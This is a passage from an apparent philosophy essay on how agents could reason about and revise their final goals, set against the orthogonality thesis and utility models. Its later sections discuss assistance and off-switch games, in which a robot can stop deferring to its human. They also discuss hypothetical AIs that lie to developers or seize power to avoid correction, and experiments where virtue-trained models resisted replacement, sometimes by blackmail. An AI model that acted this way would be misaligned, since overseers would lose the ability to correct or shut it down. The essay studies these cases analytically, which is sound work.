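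Müller and Cannon could insist that general intelligence also includes being motivated by one's conclusions about which goals are worthwhile. The second premise would then be false of generally intelligent machines, but the first wouldn't have to be about them, because a machine can escape human control without being intelligent in this fuller sense. Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do enormous damage if people designed or used it badly, though they would not call it superintelligence.

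The objection is stronger as a criticism of the utility model than as a reason to feel safe. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis mostly accept that an optimiser would ask whether its final goal is worth pursuing only if doing so served that goal. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) accepts the thesis too. It calls the ability to judge whether a goal deserves to be optimised "wisdom", and proposes that designers build it as a separate layer that governs the optimiser. The proposal leaves open how a machine could have this ability.

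Häggström also describes a middle position, which he credits to a suggestion from Armstrong. Imagine that a machine revising its goals moves through the space of possible goals until it reaches one it no longer wants to change. According to the orthogonality thesis, it could stop at almost any goal. Under the Tall Order, it could stop only at the goal that true morality prescribes. In the middle position, there might be several stopping points, some good for people and some terrible, and the one the machine reached would depend on its starting goal. Designers would then have to find out which goals a machine would keep after reflection and start it close enough to a good one.

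## How agents could reason about final ends

A machine that revised its goals until it reached one it wanted to keep would need a way to revise them, but philosophers have mostly studied how people revise theirs. One example is a student who wants to come to love music. She has signed up for a course on classical music, but symphonies bore her, and most evenings she would rather watch television. She wants to love music because she thinks people who do have something worth having, not because she wants to impress anyone.

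### Wanting to want something

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or not have a certain desire. For example, a student might have a first-order desire to watch television and a second-order desire to want to listen to music.

Someone can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients better. He doesn't want to take the drug, and he might even make sure that he can't. The student, by contrast, wants a love of music to be what gets her to concerts. Frankfurt calls this kind of desire a second-order volition. He holds that nobody can have one without already having the first-order desire to some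 degree, so the student has one only if she already has at least a faint wish to listen.

Frankfurt calls a being with desires but no second-order volitions a wanton. He contrasts two addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. One hates his addiction and always fights it without success. The other is a wanton, who never considers whether he wants the craving to move him. The wanton can still think carefully about how to get the drug, and Frankfurt allows that a wanton may have "rational faculties of a high order". This ability seems very similar to the instrumental intelligence that Müller and Cannon describe.

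An optimiser isn't necessarily a wanton in Frankfurt's sense. A paperclip maximiser that protects its goal wants its desire for paperclips to keep controlling what it does, because that will lead to more paperclips. This seems to meet Frankfurt's definition of a second-order volition. He also describes a willing addict, who is delighted with his addiction and would revive the craving if it began to fade. In his view, a person can even form second-order volitions on a whim. Reflection on ends therefore takes more than having a second-order volition, and depends on what the agent bases it on.

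If the student needs a second-order desire to approve of her first-order ones, she may need a third-order desire to approve of that one, and so on. Frankfurt sees no theoretical limit to this series. He thinks a person can end it without being arbitrary by committing herself decisively to one of her desires, because she has then decided that there is nothing further to ask. This explains how people stop, but they can still commit to a desire foolishly.

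The economist Amartya Sen proposed a similar structure for a different reason. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) complained that economists assign each person a single preference ordering and use it for too many purposes. He lists four in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006): to reflect the person's interests, represent her welfare, summarise what she thinks should be done, and describe what she chooses. He writes that somebody who had no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

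Sen suggested that people can also rank whole rankings. The ranking that describes the student's choices puts television above Bach and Bach above Mahler. She might think it better to have a ranking with Bach at the top, and better still to have one with both composers above television. This lets her recognise an improvement that falls short of the ideal and judge a ranking good without yet choosing by it. Sen mainly had morality in mind, but the structure also works for taste. It lets her express her judgement about which rankings are better, but it does not show her how to reach that judgement.

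### Making a vague end specific

Some philosophers think that much of our reasoning about ends is working out what those ends are. Aurel Kolnai, in *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962), rejected Aristotle's remark that we deliberate only about means. He argued that people also deliberate about ends, especially when several ends they care about compete. David Wiggins, in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1975), thought that readers had interpreted Aristotle too narrowly. The Greek phrase usually translated as "means" covers anything that contributes to an end, including its parts.

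Someone who wants an enjoyable holiday has to decide what would count as one for her before she can look for cheap flights. The student's end is just as vague. Loving music might mean knowing a great many works, playing the cello badly but happily, or finding a few songs deeply moving. A search program couldn't start until somebody specified which of these to look for. Suppose the student decides that she wants to follow a string quartet with pleasure. Doing so would be part of loving music, not a means to it.

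Wiggins didn't think a person could make this decision just by following a set of rules. She has to notice what matters in her situation, and may change her idea of the end when she sees what it would involve. Henry Richardson tried to make the process more orderly in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). On his account, a person specifies an end by adding details, such as when, where, how and with whom, so that whatever satisfies the new version also satisfies the old one. She then chooses the version that fits best with the rest of what she cares about.

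If the student also wants to see more of her sister, for example, she might specify her end as learning to love choral music by singing in a choir together. She can do this without deciding how many evenings with her sister a symphony is worth. A utility function has to contain such an exchange rate, which was the difficulty with justice and mercy.

The weakness of this approach is that specifying an end can't by itself show that the end is bad. Richardson allows people to revise or give up ends that don't fit with their other ends, but a cruel person's ends might fit together well.

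### Stepping back from a desire

Christine Korsgaard offers a test that an end could fail. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she starts from the fact that people can notice a desire and question it. When the student feels like turning on the television, she can ask whether the desire gives her a reason to do so. The strength of the desire can't settle this, because she is asking whether the desire should count at all. Korsgaard concludes that the student needs a principle. Following Kant, Korsgaard thinks the basic principle is the categorical imperative, which requires people to act only on principles that they could will as laws for everyone.

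In *Action, Reason and Will*, Ally (2025) sets out Korsgaard's argument that a free choice is a moral choice. When we deliberate, we have to think of ourselves as free from our inclinations, and if we choose as free beings, the categorical imperative is the fundamental principle of our choices. Ally doesn't accept the usual account of action in terms of belief and desire, but also argues that the moral law doesn't follow logically from the freedom we assume when we deliberate. A strange enough agent might step back from each of its desires and then approve only those that lead to more paperclips. Korsgaard would have to show that this agent had not really stepped back, or that a free being could not adopt its principle.

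The categorical imperative also gives the student little help, since both watching television and listening to Brahms would presumably pass. Korsgaard holds that people get many of their more particular reasons from their practical identities, the descriptions under which they value themselves, such as friend or teacher. A music lover has such reasons to go to concerts, but the student isn't a music lover yet.

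### Working to acquire a value

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about the process of working to acquire a value that one doesn't yet fully hold, which she calls "aspiration". One of her main examples is a student taking a music appreciation course.

It is hard to say what reason such a student has to listen to tonight's symphony. If her reason is the value of the music, she can't yet appreciate that value properly. If it is the grade, or the chocolate she has promised herself for getting to the end, she has no reason to listen more closely than those rewards require. Callard argues that the student acts for a "proleptic reason", which has two sides. One side appeals to the person she is now, and might involve the chocolate or a teacher she admires. The other is the value of the music, which she hopes to understand later. She knows her present grasp of her reason is inadequate, and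 she is trying to improve it.

Callard contrasts aspiration with ambition. The would-be surgeon is merely ambitious if all she wants is a surgeon's salary, because she already knows what is good about it and just has to work out how to get it. The aspiring music lover can't describe her goal well enough to plan that way. She relies on teachers, on other people's enthusiasm and on brief moments when a passage starts to make sense. Callard thinks that the later self, who understands the value, sets the standard for the earlier one.

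A cult recruit also expects to understand the cult's value later, and may be just as sincere as the student. We can't tell the two cases apart by asking them later, because both may be glad they persevered. But the student can check along the way, for example, whether she hears what her teacher points out and whether people outside the course hear it too. These checks make her trust more reasonable than the recruit's, but they don't guarantee that she is right.

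### The Humean answer

A follower of Hume can accept most of this and say that the student's reasoning always starts from something she already cares about. Bernard Williams gave the best-known version of this answer in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979). He held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from her existing motivations could lead her to do it. He called such reasons internal and doubted that there are any others.

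Williams understood motivations and deliberation broadly. A person's motivations include her loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and habits of judgement as well as her desires. When she deliberates, she can correct false beliefs, vividly imagine what an option would be like, or work out what would make for an entertaining evening. She may gain or lose desires in the process. His account therefore allows the kind of reasoning that Wiggins described. The student admires people who love music, and perhaps a song once made her cry, so she already has motivations to reason from.

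Bernard Williams thought that some people have no reason to acquire a particular final end. In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family insist that he join the army because his ancestors did, but he hates everything about military life. Williams thought that if no sound deliberation could lead from Owen's motivations to enlisting, his family can't truthfully say that he has a reason to enlist. On this view, someone who cared nothing for music, or for anything that might lead to it, would also have no reason to learn to love it.

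Korsgaard replied in *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986) that this leaves the main issue open. Even if reasons must be able to motivate a rational person, a moral argument that could move anyone rational would meet that condition, whatever else they happened to want. Williams would have to show separately that reasoning can't motivate people in this way. The student in Callard's example raises a different problem, because what she already cares about gives her only a dim idea of what she is trying to reach.

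This dispute matters less for the utility model than it may seem. Even if all deliberation starts from a person's existing concerns, the person doesn't have to judge its conclusions by those concerns. Williams allows any of the student's motivations to change in the light of the others, while an expected utility maximiser judges every change by the utility function it has when it decides. Someone can therefore agree with Hume about motivation and still think the utility model leaves out something people do.

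The natural reply is that the student does have a fixed utility function, but it is more complicated than "television good, Mahler bad". Several proposed extensions of the utility model could support this reply.

### A utility function that ranks utility functions

Richard Jeffrey brought Frankfurt's idea into decision theory in *Preference among Preferences* (1974). He treated "I prefer smoking to not smoking" as a proposition, which a person can want to be true or false like any other. A smoker can then prefer smoking to not smoking, but also prefer to have the opposite preference.

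We can picture this as a second utility function, V, which assigns numbers to ordinary utility functions. V might give a 1 to the student's current function, which ranks television above concerts, and a 5 to one that ranks concerts higher. The higher score gives her a reason to change her preferences. If she judged the change only by how much television she would get to watch, she would probably keep her current preferences, as the factory AI kept its goal.

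It is less clear how V should affect what she does this evening. *Second-Order Preferences and Instrumental Rationality* (2011) argues that second-order preferences bear only on actions that help to change or maintain first-order preferences. They neither override first-order preferences nor add weight to them. Suppose an evening of television is worth 5 to the student, an evening at a concert is worth 3, and coming to love music is worth another 10. If the concert has a 0.3 chance of making her love music, its expected utility is 3 + 0.3 × 10 = 6, so she should go. If the music is too difficult to teach her anything, she should stay at home, however much she wishes she were a music lover.

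This calculation puts her second-order preference into the same ordering as her other preferences, as *Second-Order Preferences and Instrumental Rationality* recommends. It explains how wanting to want something can sensibly guide action. But it also makes V unnecessary, because loving music is now just another outcome with a utility. The calculation doesn't help her decide whether loving music deserves a 10.

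She could add a third function, W, to assess V, but then she would need something to assess W. If she stops at V because she has made what Frankfurt calls a decisive commitment, V becomes her fixed objective. She can use V to change her taste in music, but she can't ask whether V is right.

*Preference over preferences* defines "preferring a preference" as preferring to behave as if one held it, which makes the idea easier to test because an economist can observe this in people's choices. But the definition doesn't capture what the student wants, since she could go to every concert, clap in the right places and still be bored. Frankfurt's doctor doesn't fit it either, because he wants to have the craving without acting on it.

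### Preferences that depend on attention

The student's preferences might also change because she notices more. *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2010) models an agent whose preferences depend on which properties of her options she attends to. For example, someone who has had gallstones may start to choose food by whether it is healthy rather than whether it is rich.

In their model, an agent's motivational state, M, is the set of properties that currently matter to her. She also has a weighing relation, which ranks combinations of properties. She likes option x at least as much as option y if and only if x's properties in M rank at least as high as y's. M can vary, but the weighing relation stays the same.

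Dietrich and List illustrate this with cakes that may be sweet or healthy. In an adapted version, television is easy but not beautiful, and a concert is beautiful but not easy. The student's weighing relation ranks "easy and beautiful" first, then only "beautiful", then only "easy", and then neither.

| What she attends to | Her preference |
|---|---|
| Ease only | Television |
| Beauty only | Concert |
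| Ease and beauty | Concert |
| Neither | Indifferent |

At the start of the course, she attends only to ease and prefers television. By the end she also attends to beauty and prefers the concert.

Dietrich and List prove that preferences fit this model if and only if they satisfy two axioms, provided that the set of possible motivational states is rich enough. Under the first axiom, the agent is indifferent between options that share all the properties she attends to. Under the second, her preference between two options stays the same if she starts to attend to a property that neither has. The model is also testable with an added hypothesis about attention. For instance, if a person never attends to more than three properties at a time, her preferences can't sort her options into more than 2³ = 8 levels.

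Economists usually explain such a change as the result of new information. *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (Dietrich and List, 2009) argues that this explanation doesn't cover preference changes that come from other experiences or from psychological changes. The student could learn that a fugue is beautiful by updating her probabilities only if she had already assigned some probability to its having the features she later hears. She may have had no idea that music could have such features.

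The model captures much of what happens on a music course, since teachers spend much of their time pointing things out. But it doesn't distinguish learning from distraction. An advertisement for a new television series could reverse the student's preference again by making her forget about beauty. Dietrich and List can describe the difference by comparing the properties a person attends to with those she ought to attend to, and can also require her to weigh properties in an acceptable way. They show how a theory of self-interest, a utilitarian theory and a theory that gives priority to the worst off would each specify these requirements, but the modeller has to choose which theory to use.

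Another limitation is that the weighing relation is fixed, so the student in the example ranked beauty above ease before she had ever paid attention to beauty. Dietrich and List say that this ranking can be just a disposition, which she needn't be aware of. That would be enough for someone who already had good taste and only needed to have things pointed out, but Callard's student may have no such disposition yet and be trying to form one. Dietrich and List mention that an agent has to take on a weighing relation, but their model doesn't describe how.

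### Updating utilities

Agents could also change their utilities. Vassend's *Why change your beliefs rather than your desires?* observes that decision theorists update an agent's probabilities in response to evidence but generally leave its utilities unchanged. It argues that the formal theory doesn't require this difference and that nothing else justifies it.

An example shows how flexible the theory is. Suppose an evening of television is worth 5 to the student, and a concert is worth 8 if the orchestra is good and 0 if it is bad. She thinks the two are equally likely, so the concert has an expected utility of 4 and she stays in. Then a reliable friend praises the orchestra, and she now thinks there is a 0.8 probability that it is good. This raises the concert's expected utility to 6.4, so she goes.

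She could instead have kept the probabilities at 0.5 and multiplied the utilities by 1.6 if the orchestra is good and by 0.4 if it is bad. The concert would then be worth 0.5 × 12.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 6.4, and television would be worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5. Her choice would be the same, because expected utility depends only on the products of probabilities and utilities.

This shows that the mathematics permits updating utilities, but the student has only learned something about an orchestra, not that music matters more than she thought. To learn that, she would need a rule for which experiences are evidence that something is worth wanting. She can use Bayes' rule to revise her beliefs, but the standard theory has no corresponding rule for ends.

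According to the "desire-as-belief" thesis, formulated by the philosopher David Lewis, a rational person desires something exactly as much as she believes it to be good. Evidence about what is good would then change her desires directly. Lewis saw this as a form of opposition to Hume. *Desire Expectation Invariance* refutes every version of the thesis that allows only two levels of goodness. The paper also shows that rational desires can follow expectations of goodness when goodness has many levels, without contradicting Bayesian decision theory, provided that the contents of propositions about value aren't fixed. An agent of this kind could change its ends as it learned more about what is good, but it would still need some view of what counts as evidence of goodness.

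### Uncertainty about the objective

AI researchers have developed a practical version of this approach, with a person's preferences in place of goodness. Russell wants machines to be uncertain about what people want, and he, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others turned this idea into a model called an assistance game. As *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) explains, the human and the robot share the human's reward function, but the robot doesn't fully know it at first. The human's actions are therefore evidence about what the robot should aim at. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives a formal definition in which the human knows the objective, θ, and the robot starts with a probability distribution over its possible values. The two players look for the pair of strategies with the highest expected discounted reward.

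Suppose a robot is helping the student to plan her term. It considers two objectives she might have, coming to love music or only passing the course. Action a is to sell her television and buy a season ticket for the concert hall. This scores 10 if she wants to love music and −20 if she only wants to pass. Action b is to book one cheap concert, which scores 2 either way.

| Probability that she wants to love music | Expected score of a | Expected score of b |
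|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 | 2 |

At 0.6 the robot books the cheap concert, and at 0.9 it sells the television. The change comes when the probability passes about 0.73.

Now suppose that the probability is 0.6 and the robot sees her play the same quartet three times in one evening. Its programmers have told it that she would do this with probability 0.6 if she wanted to love music, and with probability 0.1 if she only wanted to pass. By Bayes' rule, the new probability that she wants to love music is

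(0.6 × 0.6) / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.9

and the robot chooses a. It has revised its estimate of the goal in response to evidence, which neither AIXI nor the paperclip maximiser could do.

But the robot hasn't revised the rule that made the evening count as evidence. If its programmers had taken repeated listening as a sign of cramming for an exam, and swapped the two figures, the same evening would have lowered the probability to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.24) = 0.2. The expected score of a would then have been −14. The robot has no way to work out which rule is better. Its programmers could make it uncertain about the rules as well, and have it learn which fits her behaviour best, but it would then need a further rule for learning about rules. The series of utility functions above V had the same problem.

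Uncertainty does give the robot a reason to defer to the student. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can act at once, switch itself off for a score of 0, or propose an action and let the human decide whether to switch it off. Suppose our robot proposes a when its probability is 0.6. If the student always judges correctly, the robot's expected score is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, which is better than it would get by doing either a or b without asking. The paper shows that a robot has an incentive to leave the switch alone if it is uncertain about what the human wants and the human is reasonably rational.

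*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that the robot can't always trust her to be rational. Suppose that she makes the wrong decision one time in five. At 0.6, proposing a is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, so the robot still asks. At 0.9, asking is worth 6.8 and acting immediately is worth 7, so it sells her television without asking. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* finds that when the human is boundedly rational, a robot must explicitly model its uncertainty about her utility function to remain under her supervision. The example shows that modelling this uncertainty isn't sufficient, since the robot was still uncertain when it stopped asking.

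*The Specification Trap* (2025) acknowledges that assistance games improve on giving a machine a fixed target, but objects that the robot, though uncertain which utility function the human has, still assumes that a utility function is the right way to represent her values. If some values can't be compared, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, the robot is trying to estimate something that doesn't exist. The robot's own aim also never changes, because it always tries to maximise the human's utility function, even if she wants something worthless or cruel.

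An agent could use the same method on itself, treating its own final goal as something to find out about. This is closer to what the student is doing than any of the other formal models. She starts unsure whether a love of music is worth having, and she takes her experiences as evidence, but she also has to learn what they are evidence of. If the fourth symphony bores her, it may be because she will never enjoy music or hasn't yet learned to listen, and she will be better able to tell which once she has learned. An agent with fixed rules of evidence would need to know at the start how much her boredom should count.

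A robot that tries to help the student has a related problem. The definition in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* assumes that the human already knows her objective, but the student doesn't know hers. What the robot plays for her will partly determine what she comes to want, so it can't treat her preference as an existing fact to discover.

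## Accounts of agency without a separate final goal

The student learns what is worth hearing in a quartet by listening to quartets, so her standard changes as she acts on it. Peli Grietzer extends this idea to rational action in general in *After Orthogonality*, a 2026 essay in The Gradient. He argues that rational people don't have goals and that rational AIs shouldn't have them either. In his view, people take part in practices such as mathematics, friendship and craft, and reason about how to do them well.

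### Promoting mathematics mathematically

Grietzer starts from a puzzle about what friends are aiming at when they talk heart to heart. If the talk is valuable only in itself, it becomes a sort of ritual, and we overlook how it deepens the friendship. If it is valuable only as a means, it is hard to say what it is a means to, because not much of a friendship is left once we take away the things friends do together. He thinks the talk is part of the friendship in the way a note is part of a melody.

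His formula for this is "promote x x-ingly". A mathematician promotes mathematics by doing mathematics well, and an honest person promotes honesty by honest means. Borrowing from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, he describes a practice as a network of actions, dispositions to act, standards for judging actions, and resources. A practice is "eudaimonic", from the Greek word for flourishing, if actions that score highly by its standards reliably, though not always, lead to more such actions.

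His main example is the mathematician Terence Tao's account of good mathematics. Tao lists many qualities that mathematics can have, such as elegance and rigour, but thinks the best work also belongs to a larger story, building on earlier achievements and leading to new ones. He notices that work that is good in one of these ways tends to lead to work that is good in the others, and conjectures that a single notion of quality underlies them all.

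This doesn't fully define good mathematics, and Grietzer doesn't mean it to. A healthy tiger will probably still be healthy in five minutes, because its body maintains itself. The same is true of a healthy human, so self-maintenance alone doesn't distinguish a tiger from a human.

A practice can work this way only if it meets what Grietzer calls the material efficacy condition. In mathematics, this means that among the *mathematical* things a mathematician could do, the excellent ones must also be roughly the best at bringing about more excellent mathematics. The condition can fail in odd cases, for example if a billionaire offers $100 billion for mathematical research on condition that a leading mathematician does some long division by hand. But Grietzer thinks that if it failed most of the time, the phrase "mathematical excellence" wouldn't refer to anything.

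### When one good thing leads to another

Suppose that freedom reliably makes people healthier, more comfortable and longer-lived. Grietzer treats this causal link as evidence that both freedom and the things it promotes are worth valuing. Someone who wants to reduce their values to a short list of final goals may instead conclude that freedom matters only as a means, and that valuing it for itself as well would count the same benefits twice. Grietzer thinks his view matches how people argue. For example, people who defend research in quantum physics often mention the technology it has produced, without meaning that the research is valuable only for that technology.

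Unlike the formal models of changing preferences, this account gives a rule for what counts as evidence that an end is worth having. The student could ask whether listening closely improves her singing, whether singing brings her closer to her sister, and whether both make her want to listen more.

But bad things also support one another. In a criminal gang, loyalty brings in money, money attracts recruits, and the recruits strengthen the gang's code of loyalty. Grietzer admits that some kinds of "anti-excellence" spread themselves. He could reply that the gang damages the practices around it, but then he needs a way to decide which practices count. Mutual support seems to be better evidence that a set of values will last than that the values are good.

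### A practice as a utility function

A critic can also say that the mathematician is an expected utility maximiser, since any behaviour, even the twitching robot's, fits some utility function over histories. Grietzer accepts this, so he needs another way to separate his agents from optimisers. He suggests asking how much the agent's utility for a complete history of the world depends on whether the agent itself performed the action it is considering, all else being equal. For the optimisers he has in mind, who performed the action has almost no effect on the utility.

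A utility function for the mathematician would have to refer to how each piece of work builds on earlier work, judged by standards that are still developing. We would need to understand the practice before we could write the function down, so the function would explain very little. This is a reason to prefer describing her work in terms of the practice, but it doesn't prove that the utility description is false. If we could predict a mathematician's work better by supposing that she wanted as many publications as possible, that simpler utility function would be the better explanation.

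Grietzer himself uses utilities to describe how someone could value a virtue such as honesty. The agent adds two scores. One is for how honest the action is, and the other is for how honest the agent can expect its later actions to be. Both have upper limits, and the limit on the second is lower. Suppose the limits are 10 and 3:

| Option | Honesty now | Later honesty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer fully | 9 | 1 | 10 |
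| Answer less fully and spend the time learning to explain better | 8 | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| Lie to stop developers from making it less honest | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The agent will give up a little honesty today for a lot more later, but it won't tell a lie, however much future honesty is at stake. An optimiser that maximised the number of honest acts over its lifetime would lie if doing so protected enough of them.

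The same structure might help with corrigibility, which is an AI's willingness to let people correct it. An AI that maximised its lifetime total of corrigible behaviour could have a reason to seize power, to stop anyone from making it less corrigible. A flat rule against resisting correction might also fail, because a clever AI could find ways around it. Grietzer wants an AI that tries to stay corrigible using only corrigible means.

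This is an attractive answer to a real problem, but the calculation takes both the honesty ratings and the decision to care about honesty as given. Standards may improve as people practise honesty, but the formula does not include that improvement. An agent that only followed the formula would be no more able than a paperclip maximiser to ask whether its objective was worth pursuing.

### Would a mathematical AI stay within mathematics?

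Grietzer thinks practices make people safer for one another because they limit how anyone can influence the future. A scientist with a mistaken theory does little harm if she submits it as research, because other scientists will test it, but she can do much more harm by spreading it through bribery and threats. Grietzer cites the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright's point that scientists who cared only about maximising the spread of truth would predictably turn to fraud and similar methods.

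On this view, an AI devoted to promoting mathematics mathematically would try to shape the future only by producing good mathematics. But it is unclear which actions are part of doing mathematics. A human mathematician picks up a pen, takes a bus to her office, and perhaps buys amphetamines. An AI might open a programming tool, search for new papers, or strip the Earth for computing power. Grietzer thinks practices probably have natural boundaries that exclude stripping the Earth, but he calls the prospects "good, but not simple".

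Grietzer adds the idea of a support practice, which helps another practice without being part of it, as a good therapist helps a couple. This still leaves everyone else unprotected. An AI therapist on Mars could treat one couple with great tact and dismantle the Earth to become a better therapist for them. He therefore relies on virtues such as kindness, honesty and care, which he regards as practices that apply to everything an agent does. Most of the safety in his account comes from these virtues, so an AI that had mastered mathematics but not kindness would still be worrying.

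### What selects the virtues

*Aligning to Virtues*, a 2026 post, makes a similar proposal in less technical terms. It suggests training AIs to have virtues such as integrity, honour, kindness and dutifulness. A rule against lying permits misleading statements that are literally true, whereas an honest person tries to make sure others understand her correctly. The post also claims that people agree more about which politicians are honest than about which have the best aims.

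Commenters doubted that the agreement goes very deep. One asked to whom an AI would owe its duty, and pointed out that honour has led people to kill. Another said that virtues have so far come from cultural evolution, and asked how anyone would choose new ones without working out which have the best consequences. The author suggested a mixture of leaving the choice to the processes that produced the virtues we have, letting different people develop different virtues in different AIs, comparing virtues with qualities we already value, and thinking about consequences.

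That reply is a large concession, because if we choose virtues partly for their results, a virtue looks like a policy we selected through some other kind of reasoning. The agent faces the same difficulty when it has to work out what a loyal friend would do in a situation nobody foresaw. An optimiser can search for the highest-scoring option, but Grietzer's formula is as general only if something can rate any action for loyalty. He expects a language model to provide the first ratings, so the agent would be only as loyal as the model's understanding of loyalty allowed.

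A reader of the Substack edition of Grietzer's essay asked what excellence would mean for a machine. If machines by nature optimise, the essay's formula becomes "optimize optimization optimally", which is empty. If they have some other excellence, someone has to say what it is and why it would match human virtues. The reader also complained that giving machines human virtues imposes standards on them from outside, which the essay itself warns against. This complaint seems weaker, since children also learn mathematics and honesty from other people.

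*A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn, 2026) reports experiments that bear on the choice of virtues. The researchers further trained language models on answers that a model had revised to fit a "constitution", a written list of principles. One constitution described an Aristotelian virtuous agent, with honesty and justice but also autonomy and a sense of self-worth. Another described a subordinate agent that obeys people and accepts its assigned function. A third was a general list of principles about being helpful and harmless.

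The virtuous models were as good as the general ones, and better than the subordinate ones, at refusing requests for help with things like weapons and cybercrime. But when Del Pinal and colleagues presented 779 statements on topics such as gaining power and avoiding human monitoring, the virtuous models gave the most answers that would be dangerous in a very powerful AI, and the subordinate models gave the fewest. The virtuous models also resisted more than the subordinate ones in simulated workplaces where an organisation planned to replace an AI or restrict its access to tools.

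The scoring counted asking for reconsideration as resistance, along with blackmail, though most people wouldn't consider an employee dangerous for asking. The constitution also recommended autonomy, so the result isn't very surprising. Grietzer would include corrigibility among the virtues, and the researchers didn't train a model on his formula. The experiments still show that a list of admirable virtues can make an AI less willing to accept human control, so a designer has to choose the list carefully.

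### Stability under training and competition

If an optimiser creates helpers or inner processes, they may start to pursue aims of their own. Grietzer imagines a democratic government that sets up a secret police force to kill enemies of democracy, and pays it more whenever it convincingly reports finding one. The force then has an incentive to keep finding enemies, and may end up corrupting the government. If the government instead promoted democracy democratically, every department would follow the same standard as the whole. He argues that success would then strengthen that standard, because learning and natural selection tend to reinforce whatever has worked.

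This shows that bad means can corrupt a good end, but it doesn't show that an agent limited to good means will win. One critic of *Aligning to Virtues* expected an AI that plays fair to lose to one that does whatever it takes. Another commenter thought reinforcement learning almost inherently undermines virtue, because it weakens any inclination to resist temptation.

Grietzer lists four conditions that a quality such as kindness would have to meet before developers could train an AI to promote it in his way, and researchers could test them:

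1. Rewarding an AI for some kind actions makes it act kindly in new situations.
2. Acting kindly usually brings the skills and resources needed for more kindness. An actor, for instance, can get great roles by first becoming President, but also by doing well in a regional theatre and working up from there.
3. Developers can keep improving every ability they need without making the AI less kind, as a manager can become more effective without becoming ruthless.
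4. The trained AI helps to produce a better measure of kindness, in the judgement of human experts, and the process can be repeated.

If these conditions held for kindness and honesty as AI systems became more capable, that would be good evidence for his view. If an AI could improve beyond some point only by becoming less kind or honest, that would be strong evidence against it.

### Values as a product of evolution

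In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen rejects the idea of a single final goal on biological grounds. A living thing has to keep taking in energy and rebuilding its parts, or it dies. Natural selection has given animals what the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors, internal mechanisms that reject a bad action before it can kill. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. More advanced animals also have selectors that act earlier, so they avoid a thorn bush on sight.

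Heylighen argues that these mechanisms never combine into a single utility function. They often conflict, which he thinks is useful. An animal approaching food can switch to running away when a twig cracks, because fear was already present as a competing concern.

He then argues that intelligence needs values like these to decide what is relevant. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns would need to consider 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences to examine them all. The problem is much worse in the real world. A paperclip maximiser trying to remove every obstacle would have to think about rust, termites, sunspots and much else, as well as how its solutions interact. For instance, replacing wood with metal would stop the termites but increase the rust.

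Heylighen thinks that language models avoid this explosion by predicting plausible continuations of text, and that they absorb people's values along with their knowledge. Asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production, a language model would not suggest making paperclips out of people, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to such models.

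There are too many possible sequences to search exhaustively, but chess programs don't search exhaustively either. Deep Blue succeeded with one objective and rough ways of judging which positions were promising, and the corridor robot valued the key only because it led to the reward. A single final goal can therefore generate many smaller values that direct attention. Heylighen replies that such shortcuts usually depend on a particular type of problem and don't transfer easily. That may be true, but it is a claim about what machines can learn, which can't be settled by counting sequences.

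Heylighen's claim that language models give ethical answers by default also looks too strong. Del Pinal and colleagues trained a small model to be helpful and tested it before any safety training, and 96 per cent of its answers to harmful requests were unsafe. But Heylighen also thinks models need safety training, and the model was doing what a user asked, which fits his description of AI as "allotelic", meaning that its goals come from someone else.

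A second experiment on the same small model suggests that its values are fairly easy to change. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained versions of it on consequentialist, duty-based, virtuous and subordinate constitutions, with 1,000 examples each. The consequentialist version came to agree more with utilitarian statements and less with duty-based ones, and the duty-based version did the opposite. The results for the subordinate version were less clear. Training on only one type of harmful request, such as harassment, also made the models safer on other types.

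This spread from one topic to others fits Heylighen's view that a model doesn't keep its values in a separate compartment. But the same network could take on four different sets of values, as the orthogonality thesis would predict. All four came from human ethics, so the experiment provides little evidence about goals like maximising paperclips. Heylighen's view would have better support if systems trained towards one narrow objective kept failing at open-ended tasks that systems with many values could manage. A system that handled such tasks well with one fixed objective would be strong evidence against it.

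### Competition and the cost of a simple goal

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a post from April 2026, accepts that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is possible and that intelligence doesn't bring human morality with it. It disputes the expectation that an AI which keeps improving itself will stay committed to some simple goal it happened to pick up in training. Drawing on the philosopher Nick Land, it argues that competition favours agents that value intelligence itself.

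The argument depends on the disadvantages of keeping a simple goal. "Paperclip" is a concept for objects of a size that people handle. As an AI's understanding of physics changes, it has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip in terms of its new understanding, and it has to refuse improvements to itself that would alter the goal. A rival AI whose only goal is to become more intelligent has neither problem. Human history is also used as evidence, since drives for status and exploration have led to rockets and category theory.

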